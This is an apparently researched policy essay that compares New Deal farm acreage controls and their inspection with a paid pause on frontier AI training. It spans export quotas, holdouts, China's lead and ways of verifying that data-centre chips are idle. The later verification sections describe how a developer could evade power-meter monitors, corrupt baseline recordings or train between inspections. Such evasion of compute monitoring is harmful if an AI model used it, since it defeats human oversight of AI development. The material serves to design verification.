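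Hansard (1933), the record of the British Parliament, lists first-year export quotas of 200 million bushels for Canada, 110 million for Argentina, 105 million for Australia, 47 million for the United States and 50 to 54 million for the Danube countries. The negotiators expected importers to buy 560 million bushels, which left 44 to 48 million for the Soviet Union and everyone else. The Soviet negotiator asked for at least 75 million. TIME reported that he answered "Why should we?" when the others pressed him to take less.

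Argentina, which had signed the agreement, did more damage. By June 1934 it had already exceeded its quota, a British minister told Parliament, and TIME later put the excess at 34 million bushels, or 31 percent. The other three large exporters had kept their promises partly because drought had shrunk their harvests. Argentina had escaped the drought, and *Going Against the Grain* (O'Connor 1982) explains that it had too little storage for its grain. The agreement also could be enforced only through cooperation. According to Strange (1949), who worked for a Canadian grain company and opposed all such agreements, Argentina replied that others had broken the agreement first, since some importers had planted more wheat and some exporters had failed to plant less. By May 1935 the committee in charge had acknowledged that the agreement had failed.

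Export quotas did not stop farmers from growing wheat, and a country with full granaries then had a strong incentive to sell more than its quota allowed. A contract that lets a developer train a model and pays it only to withhold the release would similarly tempt the developer to release it.

Cotton had no international agreement. The United States had once supplied 60 percent of the world's cotton, but supplied about half in 1934. Brazil's cotton exports rose from about 127,000 tonnes in 1934 to 269,000 tonnes in 1938. People disagreed about the cause. The New Orleans Cotton Exchange, quoted by TIME in 1935, blamed government policies that held American prices above what the world would pay. These included the acreage cuts and loans to growers of 12 cents a pound on the 1934 crop. Wallace blamed economic nationalism and the poverty of foreign buyers, who also earned fewer dollars because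 Americans were importing less.

Both explanations are probably partly right. *An American Dilemma*, Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of race in the United States, notes that foreign cotton growing had already increased substantially in the 1920s, before the AAA existed, but also concludes that the AAA's price policy helped the country lose its foreign market. The Bankhead tax could only have made this worse, because holding American growers more firmly to their quotas raised the price Brazilians received. Wheat had similar trouble three decades later. O'Connor describes other exporters rapidly expanding their wheat acreage in 1965 while the United States reduced its own.

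### Rivals, start-ups, open models and foreign programmes

A developer that stays out of a paid pause would gain by building a better model while its rivals are paused. It could also hire their researchers and rent chips that they had given up. Prices may well fall rather than rise if the paused companies are still allowed to serve customers, because they will have more computing to sell.

Large domestic rivals are the most urgent case. The AAA could tolerate having 15 percent of cotton land outside its contracts. But if one of five frontier developers stays out, it may well train the model the government feared, and the other four will see little reason to stay in. The AI Futures Project calls voluntary limits on risk very fragile because one defection could set everyone racing again.

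A start-up has no past production, so a contract with a historical base would pay it nothing and leave officials no baseline for measuring a cut. Congress faced the same problem with farms that had never grown cotton. It let officials reserve up to 10 percent of each state's allotment for these farms and for farms with unrepresentative records. Officials estimated a new farm's crop from the average yield in its county. A pause could likewise give every company without a base a small standard allowance of research compute. Related companies would have to share one allowance, or researchers from a paused developer could found ten start-ups, each with its own allowance, and pool the results.

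Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, for anyone to download. A government could pay such a developer not to publish its next model, but nobody can recall the copies of the last one, and people who never signed a contract can keep improving them. A tax on sales would miss such a developer, so the limit would have to apply to the chips used for training.

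American law does not reach foreign AI programmes, just as it did not reach Brazilian cotton growers. But those programmes may depend on the paused companies more than Brazilian growers depended on Texan growers.

### The American lead over China

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China in AI capabilities at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. It reasons that much Chinese progress comes from training models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation, and from using algorithms that Americans discovered.

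If China follows the United States at a steady distance of 4 to 8 months, it would close that gap in 4 to 8 months at its present speed. Taking a year would mean moving only one third to two thirds as fast. A three-month American pause would then use up a quarter of the lead, or one to two months. If China's speed did not depend on copying, the same pause would use up three months, which is three quarters of a four-month lead. The estimate that China would need a year to catch up therefore depends on how much of its progress comes from copying, which is hard to observe from outside.

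Copying also helps a follower only up to the leader's level, so Chinese developers would have to find the next improvements themselves to overtake the paused American models. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies cannot yet protect their work from foreign intelligence services, so racing ahead might give China the same models soon afterwards. If the companies used a pause to improve their security, the United States might end up with a larger lead.

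A perennial objection to American pauses, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, is that Chinese models would catch up and eventually pull ahead, and that the danger from AI would remain but come from China. Amodei rejects a general pause partly for this reason. The objection is strong against a pause of a year or more, which would use up the American lead even on the AI Futures Project's figures. It is weaker against a three-month pause, after which the United States would still be ahead, though possibly by only a month. A one-month lead might matter much more than it does now if AI systems were by then doing most of the research.

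### Paying everyone, compelling outsiders, or waiting for rivals

The government could pay all non-signers to join. This relies on consent, so it needs no new powers over companies. But it gives a handful of developers great bargaining power, and the last to sign could charge the most. Open-ended payments would also attract new companies that hoped to collect them, and Congress is unlikely to pay Chinese laboratories.

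Another remedy is to bind non-signers by law, as Congress did in 1934. The Kerr-Smith tax suggests setting the rate high enough to take away what an outsider gains from the others' restraint. Suppose Anthropic keeps training while OpenAI pauses, and captures the $12.5 billion in competitive position that OpenAI loses in the earlier one-quarter example. Anthropic's research chips cost $6.0 billion for the quarter. A tax on that spending at the Bankhead rate of 50 percent would take $3.0 billion, so Anthropic would still be far ahead. The rate would have to exceed 200 percent to remove the gain, and nobody could estimate the gain with any confidence.

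A tax also lets anyone who pays it carry on. That did no harm with cotton, but it defeats the purpose if a single training run could be decisive. For the same reason, developers should not be able to trade their allowances. Cotton growers could transfer their tax-free certificates without changing the size of the national crop, but an AI developer could buy up everyone's allowances and use them all on one very large run. A ban on runs above a certain size, with a tax on research compute below it, would suit this risk better. Both could be enforced at large data centres, as the cotton tax was at gins, because most big training runs need such centres, although this would miss undeclared chips.

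Even if the law can bind every developer, the government still has reasons to pay them. Payment makes a compulsory limit easier for companies to accept and gives them less reason to evade it. In 1934, Congress combined the two approaches by paying farmers who signed contracts and taxing those who exceeded their quotas. Under a compulsory limit, the payment doesn't have to be high enough to persuade the most reluctant developer, because the limit applies whether or not that developer signs.

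The remaining option is a contract that takes effect only when every named developer has signed, and lapses if one of them breaks it. No company would then have to fear pausing alone, so the government could avoid much of the payment for lost competitive position, the largest item in the earlier example.

The condition also gives every named rival a veto. If it covers China, a Chinese refusal would prevent an American pause from starting, and a false report of Chinese cheating could end one. Argentina's reply to its accusers shows how the parties might argue over who cheated first. The contract would need to name the developers the condition covers, exclude small companies, and specify what evidence establishes a breach. It could also adjust its limits in steps, so that one violation would not end all restraint. The AI Futures Project, for example, would loosen American limits if China sped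 up and tighten them if China adopted similar rules.

LawAI proposes that the United States open the world's chip supply to China on equal terms in return for a mutual slowdown. The United States currently restricts China's access to advanced chips. LawAI argues that while these restrictions last, a ban on using AI to improve AI would leave China worse off than no deal, because better algorithms are its one chance to make up for having fewer chips. It compares the proposed bargain to the Cold War arms treaties, which both sides could accept because neither ended up dominant.

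This is payment in kind to a foreign non-signer, and it is a better answer to the Soviet negotiator's question than the wheat exporters gave. It would mean accepting parity with China, which many Americans would refuse to do. If a farm deal fails, the government can stop paying rent the next season, but if this one failed, China would keep the chips it had already received. Delivering them in small instalments, each after a period of verified restraint, would limit the loss.

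Legislation is the best way to bring domestic rivals and start-ups into the pause, because a voluntary scheme would give each large developer too much bargaining power and there are too many start-ups to sign up one by one. For foreign programmes, the only option is to offer a conditional deal. The United States could begin a short pause without such a deal, using up part of its lead, but it would need one before beginning a long pause.

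### A vote of five developers

The cotton vote gave compulsion some legitimacy. More than a million growers had a stake in it, and no single grower could decide the result. Tenants and sharecroppers could vote as well as landowners, and Wallace ordered his officials to give Black farmers an equal opportunity, at a time when Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. But according to TIME, critics charged that AAA agents who had been handing out benefit cheques were now campaigning for the tax.

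A vote of frontier developers would have few of these strengths. Under the two-thirds rule, four developers could bind a fifth, or two could bind a third. They would be voting on whether to stop a competitor, and antitrust law would normally forbid them to arrange that among themselves. The suspicion about benefit cheques would also be much stronger, since the government offers each voter about $20 billion in the earlier example.

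The tobacco rule, which counted land, would not help. If votes were weighted by compute, any developer with more than a quarter of the total could block the limit alone. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so if all of it counted, they could not reach the required three quarters even by voting together. The owners of the remaining chips, including cloud companies that rent them out, would hold the deciding votes. Giving employees a vote, as cotton tenants had, would at least bring in more people, but employees also have jobs and often shares at stake.

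The larger difficulty is that a pause mainly affects people who do not develop AI. Cotton growers voted on their own incomes, and although mills and shoppers paid for the result, a "no" would have harmed mostly the growers. When wheat growers voted down a mandatory programme in the 1960s, the government could accept their decision. A government could hardly let three AI companies veto a limit that it thought necessary to prevent a disaster.

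Developers could still vote on the details, such as how to divide a fixed amount of research compute, and Congress would learn from their votes which terms they were likely to evade. But Congress itself would have to decide to bind developers who do not sign, as it did for cotton growers in the first season, before any of them had voted.

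## How farm inspectors checked idle land

Any limit on planting, whether farmers accept it by contract or Congress imposes it, depends on somebody measuring the fields. In 1934 the AAA had about 1.2 million contracts for corn and hogs alone, and it gave most of the checking to other farmers.

### Committees of neighbours

As Monmonier (2002) explains in *Aerial Photography at the Agricultural Adjustment Administration*, from 1934 each state had a committee of three to five members that supervised county committees. The county committees paid farmers and checked their performance. Township committees, made up entirely of farmers, helped their neighbours with the forms and helped the county certify claims. In 1936 the county committees began estimating how much land each farm normally planted to soil-depleting crops, and a farmer who disputed his estimate could appeal to the state committee.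 In 1938 Congress wrote the committees into law. The conference report reproduced by The Filburn Foundation (2023) directs the Secretary of Agriculture to use them and keeps each local area within a single county.

Richard Roberts followed the system through a full year in *The Administration of the 1934 Corn-Hog Program in Iowa*. Under about 176,000 contracts, Iowa farmers agreed to raise at least 20 percent less corn and 25 percent fewer hogs than their farms had averaged in 1932 and 1933. The signers in each township elected a chairman by secret ballot, and in most townships they chose the man who had run the sign-up campaign. The chairmen formed a county board, which picked a few of its members to settle every farmer's corn and hog figures.

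Committee members earned at most $3 or $4 a day. The county deducted its expenses, about 3 percent of the total in Iowa, from farmers' payments. Because farmers paid for their own inspection, they had a reason to keep it cheap.

### Checking what a farm used to grow

Before anyone measured the 1934 crop, the committees had to establish each farm's base. Few farmers had kept good records for 1932, and some truckers signed blank statements so that farmers could fill in whatever hog sales they liked. Two neighbours, who could not be relatives, had to count the hogs on each farm and certify that they believed the signer owned them. The county committee then published the figures in local newspapers and invited confidential reports of errors. Very few counties received more than a dozen reports, but Roberts thought the threat of being reported made farmers more careful.

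A state board checked the counties in turn. It used census returns, tax assessors' records and slaughter figures to estimate what the signers in each county could have produced, and compared this with what they claimed. By its first estimates, the signers had overstated their corn acreage by 3 or 4 percent, their hogs by about 9 percent and the yield of the land they offered for rent by 10 percent or more. It makes sense that corn acreage was overstated least, because a committee member could look for last year's stubble in the field, while the evidence for a hog sold in 1932 was at most a receipt.

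The board told each county to reduce its total by correcting individual claims and strongly opposed cutting all hog claims by the same percentage. In principle this discouraged favouritism, since a committee that let a friend's exaggeration stand would have to cut someone else's claim by more. Many committee members threatened to resign rather than offend their neighbours. They stayed partly because they could not recover their expenses until Washington had accepted the county's contracts.

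### Measuring on foot

During the summer, a supervisor visited each farm under contract. Iowa planned for about 3,500 supervisors, one for every 50 contracts. The county committees nominated the supervisors and could dismiss them, and some supervisors were committee members' sons. A supervisor could not certify his own farm.

The U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Suggested Method in Measuring and Calculating the Acreage of Fields* (1934) told the inspector to measure fields with the farmer, using a 66-foot surveyor's chain or a 100-foot steel tape. A rectangle of 8 chains by 6 chains contains 48 square chains, or 4.8 acres. For a four-sided field with no parallel sides, the inspector divided it into two triangles, measured the base and height of each, and added their areas. He also drew a sketch and recorded every length so that the county office could check his arithmetic.

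Many committees used cruder methods. *Use of Aerial Photographs in Connection with Farm Programs* (Moyer, 1949) describes men who tied a rag to a bicycle wheel, walked it around the field and counted the turns. Wheat inspectors in Utah were more careful. They calibrated the wheel over a measured mile and took the angles with a plane table, a drawing board on a stand, according to the newspaper report *Measurements Must Conform to AAA*. Moyer, who by then ran the department's aerial photography, concluded that the first year's measurements were expensive and varied greatly in accuracy.

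An Iowa farmer who had planted slightly too much corn by mistake could either cut the excess for fodder before the ears developed or let it ripen and accept a penalty based on the value of an average crop on the extra land. If he cut it, the supervisor came back a few days later to check. Larger or deliberate excesses went to the county committee. State field staff then re-examined the papers for 10 to 20 percent of the farms before the county could send its certificates to Washington.

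The government paid two thirds of the corn rent, and $2 of the $5 due on each hog, soon after it accepted a corn-hog contract. The rest depended on the inspection. The conservation programme that followed in 1936 was stricter. H. R. Tolley, who ran the AAA, told radio listeners in 1937 that before paying anything the agency had to find out "what each man applying has done to earn it".

### Photographs at a known scale

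A photograph taken from straight overhead shows the boundaries of every field at once, and a clerk can measure them at a desk if he knows the scale. The method that the AAA developed had five steps:

1. A plane flew in parallel lines and took overlapping photographs at a scale of about 1 to 20,000.
2. A crew on the ground measured a distance that was visible in the picture, such as a stretch of road, and engineers used it to work out the true scale.
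3. A laboratory enlarged the print until one inch stood for 660 feet, so that one square inch stood for ten acres.
4. An operator in the county office traced the edge of each field with a planimeter, an instrument that gives the area inside any outline its pointer follows.
5. The operator multiplied the result by a correction factor for that part of the print.

The correction was necessary because a small error in scale affects both the length and the width of a field. If the plane flies 2 percent lower than the engineers assume, a 40-acre field measures about 41.6 acres. Camera tilt is harder to correct because it makes the scale larger on one side of the picture than the other, so no single factor fits the whole print.

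*Use of Aerial Photography as Applied to the Agricultural Conservation Program* (Coblentz, 1937) describes how Madison County, Ohio, discovered that the tilt of the plane was distorting its field measurements. Its engineers had measured ground distances for only every fifth or sixth photograph and assumed that the plane stayed level and at a constant height in between. When the first enlargements arrived, measurements of a large share of the fields differed by more than 5 percent from earlier ones made on the ground. The county then measured at least three lines on every photograph, using an odometer attached to a car. The average tilt was about two degrees, and tilts of five or six degrees were not uncommon. The staff could then calculate how the scale changed across each print and correct every field.

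They tested the corrected photographs on land that government surveyors had measured at 5,707.0 acres, and got 5,707.1. That total makes the method look more accurate than it was, because overestimates on some fields offset underestimates on others. But even when Coblentz added up the errors on separate farms without letting them cancel, they came to only 12.5 acres, or 0.22 percent. The uncorrected photographs overstated the total by 1 percent, although they could easily be wrong by 5 percent on a single piece of land.

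Errors that cancel out across farms matter little to a government that wants a smaller national crop, but they matter to each farmer. In the earlier wheat example, a 5 percent error on the 85 acres the farmer could plant is 4.25 acres, more than a quarter of the 15-acre cut the government was paying for. Some farmers learned from the photographs that a field they had always called 20 acres was 19 or 22. According to Moyer, some of them hired surveyors to check because there were penalties for overplanting.

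The official standard allowed errors of up to 1 percent. L. O. Howard, the chief engineer for the wheat programme in Whitman County, Washington, reported that on six representative farms the photographs differed from ground surveys by at most half a percent. Monmonier notes that Howard never mentioned tilt. In 1939 Coblentz still found average errors of 3 percent where offices estimated the scale of most photographs from a few ground measurements. The AAA could meet its standard with careful correction, but many of its offices probably did not.

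### Savings, staff and coverage

The best-known figure for aerial photography's saving over ground surveys is "at least 33%". It comes from W. N. Brown's report on a 1935 trial in six counties and assumes that a county uses the same negatives for five years. Monmonier finds that assumption reasonable, since farmers seldom moved their field boundaries, but complains that Brown gave no other cost figures. Brown's evidence on accuracy was weaker still. He reported a difference of 0.3 percent for 173 fields combined, but the six fields he listed separately were off by 0.8 to 7.1 percent. A newspaper article, *Aerial Photos Offer Accurate Farm Record*, gives costs of about 4 cents an acre from the air and 6 cents by older methods, also a saving of a third, though the newspaper may only have been repeating the official claim.

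Coblentz had better data, because he could compare neighbouring Ohio counties. Preble County saved about 20 percent in its first year, even after paying for the photographs, and about $10,000 in its second. He concluded that photography broke even in a county with 75,000 acres to measure and saved money above that, because the plane has to cover the whole county however few farms have signed up. The saving also depended on farm size, since a crew on foot can measure one 50-acre field much faster than five 10-acre fields.

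Inspectors still had to visit farms when they used aerial photographs. Whitman County had more than 2,700 farms and over half a million acres of harvested cropland. Howard's photographic staff numbered 13: six planimeter operators, five assistants who mounted the prints and checked the calculations, and two men who measured distances on the ground. Another 45 people handled field inspection: 20 two-man crews, who met the farmers and inspected the fields, plus four foremen and a general supervisor. The staff could measure a field's area from a photograph but could not reliably tell what was growing in it. Tolley said that committee members always went out to identify the crop, and that the purpose of the photographs was "not to identify crops but to provide accurate measurements".

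Aerial measurement was still an experiment in scattered counties when the Supreme Court ended the original contracts. *Aerial Photography Maps Our Farmlands* (Tubis, 1937) describes the plan for the first large programme, in which 36 crews would photograph 375,000 square miles that year. Together with the 385,000 square miles already photographed, this would cover about a quarter of the United States. Monmonier reports that the crews flew the full 375,000 square miles in 1937, and that by late 1941 the AAA had photographs of more than 90 percent of the country's agricultural land.

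### Was cheating rare?

Monmonier writes of "the rarity of cheating" and attributes it to the precise measurements and the broad membership of the committees, but he gives no figures. Nearly all inspectors worked on foot in 1934 and 1935, so precise photographs cannot explain how farmers behaved in those years.

Roberts reports that the AAA estimated that 50,000 to 60,000 of the 1.2 million corn-hog contracts in 1934, or 4 to 5 percent, fell short on corn. In Iowa, the share was a little over 3 percent for corn and 0.2 percent for hogs.

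These numbers count the violations that inspectors reported, including honest mistakes, but leave out farmers who planted too much and cut the excess in time. They also come from a drought year. Where the drought was severe, supervisors did not have to measure the corn. Instead, the supervisor and farmer could sign a statement that, in their honest opinion, the planted area was within the limit. The figure for hogs is especially hard to interpret because farmers short of feed were selling their animals early anyway, and anyone with too many pigs could give the extra ones to the relief agency before the final count in December.

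The penalties were mostly financial. A unit in Washington set them according to the size of the violation and could vary them for fraud. It could withhold the remaining payments, and the government could demand a refund if a later check showed that a farmer it had already paid had not complied. Local officials imposed no penalties for partial violations, so they did not have to fine their neighbours, but Washington could act only on what they reported.

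Committees sometimes let overstated claims through. In Benton County, Iowa, outside checkers concluded that nearly 200 farmers had overstated their 1932 and 1933 hog production. Almost half of the farmers gave in easily, but the committee supported the rest. Roberts attributes this to a state field man who had tried to make himself popular by telling the committee to approve whatever the farmers claimed.

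A much worse case came to light in Arkansas decades later, when the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Jackson County Office Operations* (2000) found more than $8.5 million in improper payments. Most of the problems arose because the county's staff and committee were willing to accommodate producers. They had enlarged farms' bases by crediting them with rice that nobody had grown, including more than 6,000 "ghost acres" that farmers had supposedly meant to plant after a wheat crop failed. One farm that had never grown rice built up a base worth over $980,000 in payments. More than $7.7 million of the total involved businesses linked to one producer. State reviewers missed the problem for years. Because its own staff had taken part, the agency did not plan to recover the money.

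Auditors went to Jackson County because officials already suspected problems there, so their findings don't show what was normal. A broader government review of later programmes, *Agriculture's Set-Aside Programs Should Be Improved*, found that most producers in the counties it examined had idled the land they promised, although some received benefits without doing so.

Inspectors also could not tell from measuring a field who ended up with the money. In the first years of the AAA, tenants widely complained that landlords were keeping payments meant for tenants. *An American Dilemma* reports that many of these complaints proved justified, even though the committees that investigated them were almost entirely white and included too many landowners. Later rules largely ended the practice.

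The record therefore supports a narrower claim than Monmonier's. By the end of the season, few farmers had visibly planted more than their contracts allowed. But farmers often exaggerated their base, and a friendly committee could accept the inflated figure.

### Why land was easy to inspect

Because land cannot be moved, a supervisor could return to the same field later in the season, and a county could use one photograph for years. Hogs, which the same contract covered, were much harder to check because a farmer could buy young pigs and pass them off as his own. Inspectors therefore needed sales receipts, neighbours' counts and a second visit in December. A supervisor who could not tell the bought pigs from the home-bred ones could not certify the farm.

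Fields are also visible from outside, so an inspector can check them without the owner's help. According to the court record in *United States v. Locke*, wheat growers refused to cooperate with their county committee. An official looked at their 1941 crop anyway, and the committee measured it from an aerial photograph.

Most crops are planted once a season and stay in the ground for months, so an inspector can visit in any of several weeks and find the same thing. A farmer cannot plant and harvest a hidden crop between two visits. There is also usually time to correct a mistake. The federal statute on the *Measurement of farms and report of plantings* calls for farms to be measured before harvest where practicable, and lets the Secretary give farmers a reasonable time to adjust.

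Inspectors could see from a field how the land had been used. Standing corn is unmistakable, and the Iowa committees could still find its stubble the next spring. A data centre is also hard to move, and satellites and electricity meters can show that it exists and is running, but they do not show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to train a new model.

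## Checking that declared chips are idle or barred from training

Farm inspectors checked idle land in five steps. Each step has a counterpart for declared compute, which means chips whose number and location the owner has reported to a verifier.

| Step | On the farm | In a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the field | County records and photographs show where it lies | Inspectors match serial numbers to a register and confirm where the chips are |
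| Measure it | A chain, a wheel or a photograph gives the acreage | Inspectors count the chips and convert them into computing power |
| See what grows | A supervisor looks at the crop | Meters, traffic records or repeated calculations indicate whether the chips are off, serving customers or training |
| Return later | The supervisor makes another visit that season | Inspectors monitor continuously or check random moments from a complete record |
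| Certify | The county sends a certificate to Washington, which pays | An auditor signs a report on how the company used its chips, and the government pays |

Counting chips is about as easy as measuring fields, but checking how the chips are used is much harder, because they can switch from serving customers' requests to training a model in seconds. A single inspection of a data centre therefore shows only how its chips are being used at the time, whereas one visit to a field could establish what it would grow that season.

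A large site may need only hours to commit a violation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) measures the compute a customer has used by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the seconds they are active. Suppose a declared site has 100,000 chips, each running at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. They could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about seven hours. A thousand of these chips would need about 29 days.

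In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate two questions about known data centres: whether the declared work is what the owner claims, and whether the chips did anything else. Most of the methods below address only one of these. Finding hidden data centres is a separate problem.

### Counting the chips and confirming where they are

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes teams that visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would add a worldwide register that follows each chip from the factory to its owner. Serial numbers would show whether a developer had switched off its new chips or its old ones.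 A count reveals the size and make-up of a company's fleet, which is not very sensitive information, but it doesn't show how the company uses its chips.

A verifier can also check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to servers in known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 100 kilometres away. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has a tracking tool that covers 100,000 of them, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The company has given no start date for location checks, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A check that accurate can usually detect a chip leaving the country but would miss a move to a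 nearby building.

The timing of a chip's replies also proves only that its private key, the secret number it uses to sign them, is nearby. Anyone who extracts the key can send the replies from another machine. For a declared site, a camera at the loading dock is probably more useful than timing replies.

### Switching the chips off

To take chips out of use, inspectors can disconnect the power and network cables, seal the racks and leave a camera running. The operator would then have to break a seal and reconnect the equipment before training anything. The inspectors don't need to know anything about the company's code, data or customers, and all the equipment they need already exists. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers seals helpful but doubts that they will stop a highly capable state in the near future, and so proposes that people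 or sensors also guard the hardware.

An ordinary electricity meter provides a second check. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulate the power use of AI chips, assuming a fixed 250 watts for each chip and up to roughly 850 more when it is working. On those figures, the site of 100,000 chips draws 110 megawatts at full load, 25 megawatts when the chips are on but idle, and very little when they are disconnected. A thousand chips working in secret would draw 1.1 megawatts. That would be obvious at a site where every chip should be disconnected, provided the meter covers all sources of power, including generators, but ordinary changes in demand would hide it at a site that serves customers.

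A contract should pay for chips that are disconnected, not merely idle, because an idle chip with its power on can start training within seconds. An inspector therefore has to watch it almost as closely as a busy one.

### Telling training from inference by electricity use

A faster meter can sometimes show what kind of work the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train one model, they all calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a fairly regular rhythm. Serving customers doesn't produce this rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

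Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote a program that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In their simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings and raised false alarms in 1 percent of the periods when the site was serving customers. The meter must take at least two readings a second, and inspectors could clamp it to a cable without the operator's help. Its readings reveal how busy the site is but nothing about the company's models.

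The study also tested eight ways of disguising training. Only one worked against the detection program, and at its strongest it hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87 percent of those runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also forced the developer to use 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to train an equally good model, so a hidden run would take much longer or need many more chips. These results are promising, but the power data came from a computer model rather than a real data centre. Because the program detects the rhythm rather than training itself, other work with a similar cycle would also set it off.

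*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports a test on real hardware, in which a probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of the chip idling, serving a model and training one. Earlier methods, built from labelled examples of training, identified training with 97 or 98 percent accuracy, but some disguises they had not been prepared for cut detection to as little as 43 percent. Kimpson instead built a monitor from recordings of permitted work alone and had it flag anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

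The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If it leaves out a permitted task, the monitor raises constant false alarms, so inspectors soon notice the omission. But if the operator trains a model while inspectors are recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors can test a monitor by running some training they know about, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every corrupted recording.

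At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would also produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run would set off many monitors at once, so inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms. A test of a single chip running a small model can't show how well ignoring them would work.

### Recording traffic and repeating the work

To confirm what a chip did, a verifier can repeat the calculation. Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a system for doing this between states that do not trust each other:

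1. A glass splitter copies the data passing through the cable that connects a group of chips to the outside.
2. A simple device turns the copy into hashes, which are short numbers that change if anyone alters the data.
3. The verifier stores the hashes, and the company keeps the data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the company must supply the matching data to a sealed computer room on its own site.
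5. Computers in that room run the declared model on the same request and compare the answers.
6. Only the verdict leaves the room.

The company cannot make up an innocent explanation later, because the new data would not match the old hashes. The method resembles the second check in Iowa, where state staff re-examined the papers for a sample of farms. Each side uses its own computers in the sealed room and the two compare results, so neither has to trust the other's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world.

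The same request can produce slightly different answers on different chips because of how the chips round numbers. Cankaya points to software that gets identical results on several kinds of Nvidia chip by controlling the order of the calculations. Without similar software, honest companies would often fail the test.

A successful repeat proves that the declared work was real, but not that the chips did nothing else. Scher and Thiergart propose that a data centre account for enough of its chip-hours that too few are left for a forbidden run. Over 30 days, the site of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 694,000 of them, so the company would have to account for more than 99 percent of its chips' time.

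The method also involves the company's most sensitive secrets, including the model and customers' conversations. Cankaya's proposal would keep them on the company's premises, but the sealed room would be an attractive target for spies. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement mathematically without revealing the underlying data, could one day make the room unnecessary. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that recent policy analyses consider them promising but still impractical for the largest models.

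Cankaya wants a system that inspectors could install within weeks or months using parts already on sale, but nobody has built the whole system. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note on the recording devices, Cankaya lists unsolved engineering questions about the links between chips, which carry far more data than the outside connection, and asks for demonstrations and pilot projects.

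### How many of 100,000 chips to inspect

Inspectors do not have to check every chip. Suppose the contract bars all 100,000 from training, and inspectors choose some at random and always recognise training when they see it. If N is the number of chips, K the number in forbidden use and n the number inspected, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)^K

| Chips inspected | 10 in forbidden use | 100 in forbidden use | 1,000 in forbidden use |
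|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.1%) | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 5,000 (5%) | 40% | 99% | more than 99.9% |

To have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation, inspectors would need to check about 300 chips if 1,000 were in forbidden use, but about 26,000 if only ten were. A training run on fewer chips takes longer, giving inspectors more time to catch it. At the speed assumed earlier, 100 chips would need more than nine months to reach 10^24 FLOP. If inspectors checked a new random sample of 1,000 chips each month, they would have a better than 99.9 percent chance of catching the run before it finished.

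These odds assume that the operator cannot stop the forbidden work when the inspectors arrive, but a developer can stop a training run almost at once. It could also use the whole site for seven hours between two visits.

Inspectors can solve this by sampling moments as well as chips. Suppose a reliable record covers all 72 million chip-hours in the month, and inspectors check 300 of them at random. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes up almost 1 percent of the total, so they have about a 95 percent chance of finding part of it, whether it used 1,000 chips for most of the month or every chip for seven hours. Continuous recording with occasional checks is therefore much better than a thorough inspection once a season. But the record has to be complete, because inspectors cannot sample an hour that is missing from it.

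If the test recognises training only half the time, the chance of catching the run falls to about 77 percent. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted work, inspectors will face about three false alarms a month. Cankaya warns that a cheat could dismiss a real detection as a malfunction, and that a verifier who treats every malfunction as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The parties would have to agree in advance how to investigate an alarm and how much the company must reveal at each stage.

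A cheating developer has to avoid detection every time, so a modest sample can strongly deter cheating if the penalty is large. In the earlier one-quarter example, the government would pay Anthropic $20.8 billion. If it withheld the money until the checks were complete, and the chance of discovery were 95 percent, cheating would cost the company almost $20 billion on average. That might not deter the company if the secret model would put it permanently ahead.

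### Filling the spare capacity

A verifier can deal with unexplained chip time by filling it with calculations whose answers are easy to check, much like the puzzles that bitcoin miners solve. If customers' requests take up 60 percent of a chip's time, for example, the verifier could send it enough calculations to fill the other 40 percent. If the chip were used for training during part of that time, it would return too few answers. The AI Futures Project lists this kind of work among the things a pause could target.

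The same idea works for memory. The verifier sends random numbers until they fill the memory, then asks for them back. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so a machine that returns all of them had no room to keep a half-trained model. *Memory Wipes*, by Amodo, the engineering firm that hosted Kimpson's test chip, describes trying this on a set of H200s. The firm wants a wipe to take minutes rather than hours, and expects that a small part of the memory may be impossible to clear.

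Neither method exposes secrets, since the calculations and the numbers are unrelated to the company's work. Both require the answers to come from the declared chip rather than another computer nearby, so inspectors would have to control the chip's connections. They would also need to know exactly how fast the chip is. The memory test exists as an early prototype, but filling the spare time of a busy commercial site would need much more development.

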